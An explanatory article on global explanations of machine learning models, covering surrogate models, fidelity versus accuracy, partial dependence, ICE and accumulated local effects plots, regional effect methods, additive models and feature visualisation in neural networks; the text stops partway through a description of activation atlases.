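# Explaining a Whole Machine Learning Model: Visualisation, Decision Rules and the Case of Interpretable Decision Sets

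## What is a global explanation of a model?

A global explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves over its whole range of inputs, whereas a local explanation accounts for only one prediction. Global explanations are usually pictures or rules. The pictures show how a model's predictions change with its inputs, or what a neural network has learned internally. The rules state, in if-then form, which inputs lead to which prediction. Research on the subject goes back at least to the early 1990s, and it has grown as people in medicine, finance and the courts have begun to use models they cannot understand.

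### Classifiers and black boxes

Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. Consider a bank that wants to predict whether loan applicants will pay the money back. Each applicant comes with features (income, age, the size of the loan, missed payments on earlier debts), and the classes are "repay" and "default". The bank also has records of how thousands of past loans ended, and these known outcomes are the true labels. A learning algorithm searches some family of models for the member whose predictions differ least from the labels. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, measure the difference as an average penalty, which for $n$ past loans is

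$$\text{average penalty}(h) = \frac{S(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + S(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

where $x_i$ stands for the features of past borrower $i$, $h(x_i)$ for the prediction of model $h$, $y_i$ for the true label and $S$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. The model with the lowest average is the one that the bank applies to new applicants.

This formula does not favour models that a loan officer could follow. If the family contains only short lists of conditions, the officer can read the chosen model. If it contains random forests, the chosen model may consist of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the applicant, and the forest combines their answers into one prediction. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and few of the weights correspond to anything a banker would recognise. Each step is plain arithmetic, and the bank may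 have every number on file, but too many numbers act together for a person to keep them all in mind.

That is one sense of "black box". In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also applies the term to models that their owners keep secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Secrecy and complexity need not go together, and a secret model need not be more accurate than a simple public one. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS.

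### Global and local

An applicant who is refused a loan by a bank's model wants to know why. A local explanation answers that question for the one case, for instance by showing that two missed payments outweighed a good income. The bank's head of lending wants to know what sort of applicant the model refuses. That requires a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all applicants.

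*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both local and global explanations as simple models that closely approximate the black box on some region of the inputs. A local explanation covers a small ball around one input, while a global explanation covers the whole region relevant to the task, such as the part of the input space where people intend to use the model. A global explanation of a loan model therefore need not cover an applicant aged 200. The simple model's complexity must stay under a chosen limit, and its error must be close to the smallest error that any model of its family can reach. A model that fits the black box poorly can still qualify if no other in its family fits much better, so a reader also needs to know the size of the error.

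Researchers have tried to explain a whole model by collecting enough local explanations to cover all of it. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, object that such a collection leaves unclear which local explanation applies to which part of the input space. Still, there is some evidence that people can form a general idea of a model from a series of single cases.

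In a widely used classification of the field, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) reviewed 226 papers and sorted explanations first by scale. Their examples of global explanation are model visualisation, decision rules and interpretable approximations of complex models. These categories overlap because visualisation and rules are forms that an explanation can take, while approximation is a way of obtaining one, and an approximation may itself consist of rules. According to the paper, local explanations are thought to overwhelm novices less and to suit the study of odd cases.

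### The model itself, or a copy of it

Suppose the bank publishes ten rules and calls them an explanation of its lending model. There are two quite different things this could mean.

The rules may be the model the bank uses to decide on loans, trained on the outcomes of past loans. Such a model is interpretable by design, meaning that it is simple enough to be its own explanation. Alternatively, the bank may still use a random forest, and an analyst may have trained a small set of rules to reproduce the forest's predictions on past applicants. The rules are then a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a black box and that people read in its place. In Burkart and Huber's notation, the two procedures differ only in whether the simple model's prediction is compared with the true label $y_i$ or with the black box's prediction $b(x_i)$.

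The two sets of rules look alike on paper, and both can be wrong about borrowers. Only the surrogate can also be wrong about the model, because the other set of rules is the model. Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong about the model somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that does not fit the bank's actual decision.

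Rudin also objects that a surrogate can use different features from the model it imitates, even if their predictions agree perfectly. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". The objection is sound for anyone who wants to know what a model computes, but weaker for someone who wants to know how its predictions differ across groups, because a summary of predictions is what that person needs.

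Interpretable decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, have been used both as models in their own right and as surrogates for other models. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, introduced them as models interpretable by design and trained them on true labels, such as how defendants behaved after release on bail. A year later, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues adapted them to serve as surrogates for any black-box classifier. Some global explanations are neither interpretable models nor surrogates, such as a plot of the black box's own predictions, which involves no second model.

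### Accuracy and fidelity

With two models in play, "how good is it?" splits into separate questions. Accuracy is how often a model's predictions match the true labels. Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. For an explanation $g$, a black box $b$ and $n$ cases,

$$\text{fidelity}(g,b) = \frac{\text{number of cases with } g(x_i) = b(x_i)}{n}$$

This formula does not use the true labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that use this test, which compares a surrogate's outputs with the black box's. The earliest is from 1995.

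An example with ten invented loan applicants shows how much the two measures can differ. Rule A predicts default for applicants with an income under 30,000, and Rule B predicts default for applicants with a missed payment. Each rule predicts repayment for everyone else.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payment | True outcome | Black box | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | no | repay | repay | repay | repay |
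| 2 | 48 | no | repay | repay | repay | repay |
| 3 | 23 | no | repay | repay | default | repay |
| 4 | 24 | no | repay | default | default | repay |
| 5 | 21 | no | repay | default | default | repay |
| 6 | 19 | no | repay | default | default | repay |
| 7 | 55 | yes | default | repay | repay | default |
| 8 | 44 | yes | default | repay | repay | default |
| 9 | 28 | yes | default | default | default | default |
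| 10 | 22 | no | default | default | default | repay |

The black box is right about five of the ten applicants. Rule A matches the black box's prediction for nine of them, a fidelity of 0.9, but matches the true outcome for only four, an accuracy of 0.4. Rule B has an accuracy of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.4. Rule B is a far better guide to lending, but it is nearly useless as an explanation of this black box. Rule A shows what is wrong with the black box, which relies on income when missed payments matter more.

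The gap between fidelity and accuracy depends on the black box being inaccurate. An explanation can be wrong only where it disagrees with the black box or where the black box is wrong, so its accuracy is at least fidelity plus the black box's accuracy minus 1. If the black box is right 95% of the time and fidelity is 0.90, the explanation must be right at least 85% of the time.

Even then, the explanation may lose whatever made the black box more accurate than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Because costs are numbers rather than classes, Eshbaugh scored everything by $R^2$, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate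 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. Someone who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs would therefore have done better to use the directly trained linear model than the surrogate.

A fidelity score also means little unless the reader knows which cases it was measured on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average squared difference between two predicted probabilities over a stated distribution of inputs. In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 across the middle of the income range but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Fidelity also depends on the mix of classes. If a bank's model predicts repayment for 90 applicants in 100, a surrogate that predicts repayment for everyone has a fidelity of 0.90 but explains none of the refusals. Some researchers therefore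 compute fidelity for each class separately.

### Coverage and comprehensibility

Another measure of an explanation made of rules is its coverage, the share of cases that satisfy at least one rule. The rest receive a default class, usually the most common one. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec report the fraction uncovered, which was 0.13 for their decision set on medical records, so its coverage was 0.87. Coverage matters because one narrow rule may agree with the black box on every case that satisfies it and still leave almost all of the model undescribed.

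Comprehensibility is how well and how quickly people can understand and use an explanation. Researchers measure it by asking people questions they must answer from the explanation and recording their speed and mistakes. More often, they estimate it from the explanation's size, meaning the number of rules or the number of conditions in each. Size is easy to measure, and nobody disputes the estimate at the extremes. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues note that a decision tree a hundred levels deep is not interpretable, although small decision trees are a standard example of a readable model. Between the extremes, size is only a rough guide, because two sets of ten rules can differ a good deal in how easily people follow them.

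A more faithful explanation is often harder to understand. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The surrogates reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 against the models, with a median of 128 terms each. A surrogate of the kind an analyst would fit, with 42 terms, reached 0.959. Few doctors would find either easy to read, and the 0.017 gain in $R^2$ seems too small to justify giving a reader 86 more terms.

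### Who asks, and what they ask

Mohseni and colleagues divide the audience into AI experts, who build models; data experts, including doctors and other specialists who use models without knowing the algorithms in detail; and novices, who meet AI in everyday products. A borrower who is refused a loan is a novice and mostly needs a local explanation. The people who want global explanations are largely developers, auditors and domain experts.

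A developer wants to find and fix anything the model has learned that it should not have. After reading Rule A in the table above, the developer would re-examine how the model handles missed payments.

An auditor asks whether the model systematically treats people wrongly, for example whether it refuses women more often than men with the same finances. Auditors often have no access to a model's design, so they feed it inputs and study the outputs. To test how much this can reveal, Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models, such as a group of patients whose risk the model understated. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only the models' predictions. However, 60% of the 1,089 checkable problems it reported failed a check against the model, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count.

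Domain experts want to compare the model with what they already know about the subject. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has a model that predicts depression and asks how its predictions differ between groups of patients who exercise or smoke to different degrees. If the answer contradicts medical experience, the doctor either has reason to distrust the model or has learned something new about depression. High fidelity doesn't show which is the case, because a faithful explanation also reproduces any noise the model has learned. In the stroke models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships that standard medical knowledge would not predict. Liu and Yang checked them on patients who had entered the trial later, and 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly drawn pairs of features.

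## What do plots of inputs against predictions reveal?

A doctor or a head of lending who wants to compare a model with experience usually starts with one feature at a time. A lender, for example, might want to see how the predicted risk of default changes as income rises. An analyst can plot this as a curve, with income along the bottom and the prediction up the side, using only the model's inputs and outputs. But every prediction depends on all the features together, so the analyst has to decide what values the other features should take while income varies. The plots in common use differ mainly in how the other values are chosen.

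### Partial dependence and ICE curves

In 2001 the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence (PD) plot, which shows the average prediction as the analyst sets one feature to each of its values in turn. For income in a lending model, the steps are:

1. Pick an income, such as 20,000.
2. Give every applicant in the data that income, and leave their other features alone.
3. Run the model on these altered applicants and average its predictions.
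4. Do the same for other incomes, and join the averages with a line.

Let $b$ be the black box, $v$ the chosen income and $r_i$ all the other features of applicant $i$. With $n$ applicants,

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{b(v, r_1) + b(v, r_2) + \dots + b(v, r_n)}{n}$$

For a classifier, $b$ here is usually a probability, such as the probability of default, because a curve of predicted classes alone would show very little.

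In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed leaving out the averaging and drawing one curve per case, which they named an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The ICE curve of applicant $i$ is $b(v, r_i)$ as $v$ varies, which is what the model would predict for that applicant at every income. The PD curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

The shapes of the ICE curves show whether the average is a fair summary. If a given income adds the same amount to every applicant's prediction, whatever their other features, the model has the form $b(v, r) = g(v) + h(r)$ and the ICE curves are parallel, differing only in height. If the curves have different shapes, the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of income on the prediction depends on some other feature. Differences in height can make differences in shape hard to see,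 so Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to start from a common point.

### Correlated features and extrapolation

Step 2 of the recipe can produce applicants who could not exist. If the data contain students and surgeons, the analyst will at some point give a surgeon's income to a 19-year-old student with no job. The model still returns a prediction for this applicant, and that prediction goes into the average. This is extrapolation, which means using a model in a region where it had no data to learn from.

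A small example shows how much damage this can do. Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the data and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and let the model be

$$b(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

For every real case the second term is zero, so the prediction is simply $x_1$. Now compute the PD curve at $x_1 = 0$. The analyst sets $x_1$ to 0 for every case and leaves $x_2$ where it was. A case with $x_2 = 1$ now gets a prediction of 10, although no real case gets more than 1. Averaging $10x_2^2$ over all values of $x_2$ between 0 and 1 gives 3.33. The same calculation at any other value $v$ gives

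$$\text{PD}(v) = v + 10\left[\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}\right]$$

| $x_1$ | Prediction for a real case | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 |

The PD curve falls and then climbs, while the predictions for real cases rise in a straight line. The curve is correct in one sense, because the model would predict 10 for a case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. That would matter to someone who expected such cases. But the curve is badly misleading as a description of how the model behaves on the data it is meant for.

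The formula in this example specifies the strange behaviour away from the data, whereas in a trained model such behaviour is an accident of training, because there were no data there to correct it. To test the effect of this, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and a true outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$, and fitted a regression tree with 100 end points. At low values of $x_1$ the tree's PD curve was far too high, because it averaged in predictions for cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, which did not occur in the data.

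Apley then added noise to the outcomes and used a neural network, repeating the experiment 50 times with new data. The network predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $r^2$ between 0.965 and 0.975 against a theoretical limit of 0.972. But on many of the 50 runs, its PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A good accuracy score therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable PD curve, because accuracy is measured on realistic cases, while the curve also includes predictions for unrealistic ones.

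The problem is also common. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe correlation as the norm in large datasets that come from observation rather than experiment. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, write that explanation methods in engineering still handle highly correlated inputs poorly.

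ICE curves offer a partial check on extrapolation. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual input value, so there is no data in a range where none of the curves has a dot. They applied this to a neural network that predicted quality scores for white wines. For wines low in alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose as pH increased. The rising part had no dots, and Goldstein and colleagues attributed it to extrapolation from the stronger wines.

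### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy was the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which Apley and Jingyu Zhu published in its final form in 2020. An ALE curve adds up small changes in prediction, and it measures each change only on cases that lie near that value of the feature. The steps are:

1. Cut the range of the feature into intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the top of the interval and once with it at the bottom, keeping the case's other features as they are. Record the difference.
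3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add the averages up from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

If interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ cases, the curve before the final shift is

$$\text{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[ b(z_k, r_i) - b(z_{k-1}, r_i) \right]$$

where $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$.

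In the worked example, the range of $x_1$ can be split into ten intervals of width 0.1. Every case in the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 also has $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.4, because $x_2$ equals $x_1$. For a case with $x_2 = 0.3$, moving $x_1$ from the bottom of the interval to the top changes the prediction from 0.3 to 0.5, a difference of 0.2. For a case with $x_2 = 0.4$, both predictions are 0.4, so the difference is 0. The difference falls evenly as $x_2$ rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the average is 0.1. The average is also 0.1 in every other interval. Adding up these averages produces a straight line that rises by 1 between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, just as the predictions for real cases do. The analyst still moves cases off the data, but never by more than the width of an interval.

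Apley shows that averaging the predictions of real cases near each value mixes the effects of correlated features, even though it avoids invented cases. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the two features are nearly equal. The cases near $x_1 = 0.5$ have an average prediction of about $0.5 + 0.25$, where the $0.25$ comes from $x_2$. The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore come out almost the same. ALE avoids this by running the model twice on each case, changing $x_1$ but keeping $x_2$, and subtracting one prediction from the other, so that $x_2^2$ cancels.

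ALE plots also take less computation than PD plots. A PD curve with 50 points needs 50 predictions for every case, while an ALE curve needs two, however many intervals there are. PD therefore needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one feature, and 625 times as many for a plot of two features together.

ALE plots cannot, however, settle which of two inseparable features drives the predictions. The model $x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$, for example, makes exactly the same predictions as the first model on the data above, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, but its ALE curve is flat for $x_1$ and rises for $x_2$. Both models' plots describe their formulas correctly, but no real case could distinguish the two models, so a reader has no grounds for taking either plot as evidence about the world. Zhu and Apley say explicitly that they aim to describe how each feature affects a given function mathematically.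 To show how this differs from an effect in the world, they give the example of a model that predicts scurvy in sailors from their citrus consumption. The model would show a strong effect of citrus, but boiled citrus juice didn't prevent scurvy, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that does.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

ALE deals with extrapolation, but ALE curves, like PD curves, are still averages. If a feature raises the prediction for half of the cases and lowers it for the other half, the average can be flat. Researchers call this aggregation bias.

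Goldstein and colleagues simulated a simple example of this, in which $x_2$ had a slope of $-5$ when a third feature was negative and $+5$ otherwise. They trained a boosted model (a sum of many small decision trees) on 1,000 cases. The PD curve for $x_2$ was close to flat, as if the feature didn't matter. The ICE plot showed two bundles of lines, one going up and one going down.

The same thing happened with data from a clinical trial for depression, in which 156 people received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. Its PD plot showed no difference between the treatments, so a doctor who saw only that plot would have concluded that the choice was unimportant. But the ICE curves crossed, because switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted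 score by anything from $-3$ to $+3$ points on the Hamilton scale of depression, depending on the patient. That range is large enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted better results on therapy for married patients and on the drug for unmarried patients.

Crossing curves can also come from noise that the model has learned. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 datasets in which treatment had no interactions, trained the same kind of model on each, and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 resulting plots. If there were no true interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in twenty. The real plot was easy to spot for the depression data but much less distinct for the wine data, where they considered the evidence for an interaction with pH modest.

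When features are correlated and interact strongly, it may not be clear what a single curve should look like. Apley works through the model $x_1 x_2$ with two normally distributed features whose correlation is $\rho$. The PD curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. Either curve is defensible, but Apley thinks the dispute is largely academic, since anyone who wants to understand this model has to look at both features together. PD and ALE have versions for pairs of features, which produce a surface instead of a curve, but there is no practical way to draw the result for more than two features.

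### Splitting the data into regions

ICE plots can show that a model contains interactions, but they don't identify the features responsible. A reader may not see any pattern in several hundred overlapping curves. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) presents a method that searches for patterns automatically. It divides the data into regions where the ICE curves have similar shapes and draws a separate PD curve for each.

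The method needs a measure of how much the curves in a region disagree. For a region $G$, REPID uses

$$R(G) = \sum_{v} \sum_{i \text{ in } G} \left[ \text{ICE}_i(v) - \text{PD}_G(v) \right]^2$$

after shifting every curve to have a mean of zero, so that only shape counts. If all the curves in the region are parallel, $R(G)$ is zero. The algorithm tries every possible split of the data on every other feature ("sex is female", "fare is at most 50") and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total disagreement in the two halves. It then splits each half in the same way, and stops when further splits gain too little.

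Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on 500 simulated cases and a random forest of 500 trees. In the true function the slope of $x_2$ was 16, 8, 0 or $-8$, depending on whether $x_1$ was positive and whether $x_3$ was 0. A single PD curve would have had a slope near the average of 4, which was wrong for all four groups. REPID split first on $x_3$, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement. It then split both halves on $x_1$, which gave four curves and removed another 14%, for a total of 97.5%. REPID had found both interacting features in the right order of strength.

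Real data are less tidy. For a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic, the ordinary PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID divided the passengers by sex, class and fare. Among men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between infancy and the twenties. Among women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the better classes, it was high at every age. The ordinary curve describes neither group well. Even after this split into regions, 36% of the disagreement between the ICE curves remained.

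REPID handles only one feature at a time and may divide the data differently for each, so a reader who wants to understand age and fare could face two unrelated sets of regions. It also relies on ICE curves, so it extrapolates as they do. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises REPID into a framework called GADGET. The user chooses which features' effects to study and which features may define regions. GADGET then looks for splits that reduce the disagreement summed over all the studied features, which gives one set of regions for all of them. It works with PD, ALE and plots of SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the features. REPID is the special case with PD and a single studied feature.

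In their bicycle rental example, the hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and other days. The single global curve represents neither pattern, but one split separates them. In a simulation where the slope of $x_1$ was 3 or $-3$ depending on the sign of $x_3$, GADGET split the data once, at $x_3 \approx 0$, which left almost no disagreement.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the disagreement falls to zero with enough splits, provided the user has allowed splits on every feature involved in an interaction. They don't recommend splitting that far. A tree of splits six levels deep can produce 64 regions, each needing its own curve for every feature of interest. With two or three regions, the plots remain easy to read but hide the weaker interactions. The conditions that define the regions are if-then statements, so a regional plot already partly resembles a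 set of rules.

### How accurate are the curves?

A PD or ALE plot is an estimate from a limited amount of data, and it can be wrong even with independent features and no interactions. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out where the errors come from. Their yardstick is the curve that an analyst would get by applying the same method to the true relationship between features and outcome. This is stricter than asking whether the plot describes the model, because errors of the model count too. They show that

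$$\text{expected squared error} = (\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

Model bias is the systematic error a learning algorithm makes, however often one retrains it on new samples. Estimation bias comes from the way the analyst computes the curve. For PD, it is zero if the analyst uses holdout data (cases not used in training), but it may not be with training data. ALE has two further sources of estimation bias, the finite width of its intervals and the possibility that some are empty. Model variance is how much the curve changes when one retrains the model on a new sample. Estimation variance is how much it changes when only the cases used for averaging are different.

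The estimation variance is proportional to $1/n$ for a PD curve and roughly proportional to $K/n$ for ALE, where $K$ is the number of intervals, because each ALE average uses only the cases in one interval. With 1,000 cases and 100 intervals, each average uses about ten cases. The variance also depends on interactions. If a feature has none in the model, all its centred ICE curves are identical, so the choice of cases does not affect the average.

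Practitioners have argued in online forums over whether to draw these plots from training data or holdout data. Training data are more plentiful, but the model may have overfitted them, meaning it has learned their noise. Heiß and colleagues ran simulations with three known functions, one of them a physics formula for the interference of waves, and with samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases. They trained XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, and a generalised additive model that sums one smooth curve per feature and one surface per pair of features. They tuned one version of each model well and made another overfit on purpose. For every model, they computed the plots on the training data, on a fifth of the data held out from training, and by five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, draws each one's curve on the fifth of the data it has not seen, and averages the five curves.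 They repeated each combination 30 times.

The table gives the mean squared errors of the curves for $x_1$ with well-tuned models and 1,250 cases. The true function was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1 x_2$, and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9.

| Model and plot | Training data | Holdout data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, PD | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| Additive model, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
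| XGBoost, PD | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Training data gave the best results in every row. The theoretically possible bias was negligible in practice, even for overfitted models, and the benefit of having more cases outweighed it. Holdout data gave especially poor results for ALE. With the overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of the ALE curve for $x_1$ was 0.10 on training data and 0.53 on holdout data. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models, because averaging five models cancels some of the chance patterns each has learned. It cut the variance of the overfitted XGBoost model's PD curve for $x_2$ from 0.23 to 0.13.

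The rows differ much more than the columns. XGBoost's PD error on training data is 17 times its ALE error. The comparison is not exact because the two plots have different true curves, but extrapolation probably explains the gap. Trees give constant predictions beyond the edge of their data, and with a correlation of 0.9 a PD curve depends heavily on that region. The additive model had the right form for this function, so it could extrapolate correctly, and its PD error was small. More data did little to improve XGBoost's PD curve. With 10,000 cases, its PD error on holdout data was still 0.18, while its ALE error had fallen from 0.047 to 0.005. For an analyst with correlated features and a tree-based model, the choice of plot therefore matters more than which data are used to draw it.

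These results come from problems with few features and from two kinds of model, so they may not hold for data with hundreds of features. Heiß and colleagues also have no theory yet for curves computed by cross-validation.

### Models that consist of their curves

All the plots so far are summaries of a model that does something more complicated. A generalised additive model removes the difference between summary and model. It has the form

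$$\text{score}(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

where $c$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that the algorithm learns from data. To make a prediction, one reads a number off each curve and adds them up. For a yes-or-no outcome the sum is usually on the scale of log-odds, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability. A complete set of plots of the curves is a complete description of the model, which is therefore interpretable by design. Nothing is left for the plots to approximate.

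For such a model, the different kinds of plot also agree. Apley shows that both PD and ALE return the additive model's own curves, apart from a vertical shift, and Goldstein and colleagues' argument implies that all the ICE curves are parallel. Both results hold when the plots show the model's score. If they show probabilities instead, the ICE curves are no longer exactly parallel, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 further than a probability of 0.95.

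A medical case made these models well known. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, feared that it had learned others nobody had noticed, and chose a simpler and less accurate model.

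Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recounted this history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and returned to pneumonia data with an additive model. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time it was visible, and a doctor could remove or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. A PD plot of the neural network might well have exposed the asthma pattern too, if someone had drawn one, but it would not have provided a way to correct it.

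A purely additive model cannot represent interactions between features. Caruana and colleagues' model therefore included terms for selected pairs of features, $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$, each of which a reader can inspect as a coloured map. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used implementation of this design, build each feature's curve from many small trees that use only that feature. The training algorithm cycles through the features, making a slight correction for each one, and then adds the pairs that improve the predictions most.

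An additive model with the right pairs of features could exactly represent every simulated function in which Goldstein and colleagues and both of Herbinger's papers hid opposite effects, because none of these functions contains an interaction of more than two features. Such a model can also work well in practice, as in Heiß and colleagues' results in the table above, where its curves have a far smaller error than those of XGBoost. However, their function suited the additive model perfectly, since it consists of two single-feature terms and one pair. If a low income led to default only among applicants who also had a missed payment and a large loan, a model restricted to pairs could only approximate that effect, and a random forest might predict better.

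Even when a plot shows a model exactly, a different model may fit the data equally well. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the additive models $x_1$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ make the same predictions for every real case, yet the plot for $x_2$ is flat in the first model and slopes downward in the second. Details of the training algorithm determine which model an analyst gets. When features are strongly correlated, a surprising curve in an additive model may reflect how the algorithm divided the effect among them, so it makes sense to check this before asking what the curve might mean for medicine or lending.

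## What do pictures of a neural network's inner workings reveal?

PD and ALE plots suit features that mean something on their own, such as income or age. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels, and plotting the probability of "cat" against one pixel's brightness would be almost useless. Researchers who study image classifiers have therefore tried to visualise what the network computes between the pixels and the prediction.

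### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron is a small step of arithmetic inside the network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function just replaces negative sums with zero:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_m x_m + c)$$

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a set of neurons that process the previous layer's outputs in parallel.

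In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a channel applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the image contains the pattern the weights match. Much of the literature treats a whole channel as one neuron and uses "unit" for either. Most of the early work is on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

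### Feature visualisation

A feature visualisation is an artificial image that excites one neuron, channel or class as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, and a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues made it popular. The computer starts from random noise and works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

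$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ a(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty on unrealistic images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

A viewer can conclude that the pattern in the picture strongly excites the unit. In InceptionV1, the pictures for early layers tend to show stripes, colours and textures, while those for later layers show parts of objects.

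The penalty strongly affects the result. Without one, the optimisation produces noise that people can't interpret. Some researchers blur the image at each step, or require it to keep activating the unit when shifted or rotated slightly. Others search only among images that a generative model can produce. Those pictures look realistic, but it is unclear how much of what they show comes from the generative model rather than the network under study.

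Olah's version needed a dozen kinds of transformation to work on VGG, an older network, and Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern networks however many are used. Their method treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs and optimises only the phase (where the peaks of each wave fall), because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, have since made visualisations for vision transformers, a newer design, including their intermediate layers.

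### Activation atlases

One picture per unit soon becomes unmanageable, since a large network has many thousands of units and a photograph excites many of them together. Shan Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases in 2019 to show which combinations occur. The steps are:

1. Run a large number of images through the network, and record the activations of all the neurons in one layer as a list of numbers.
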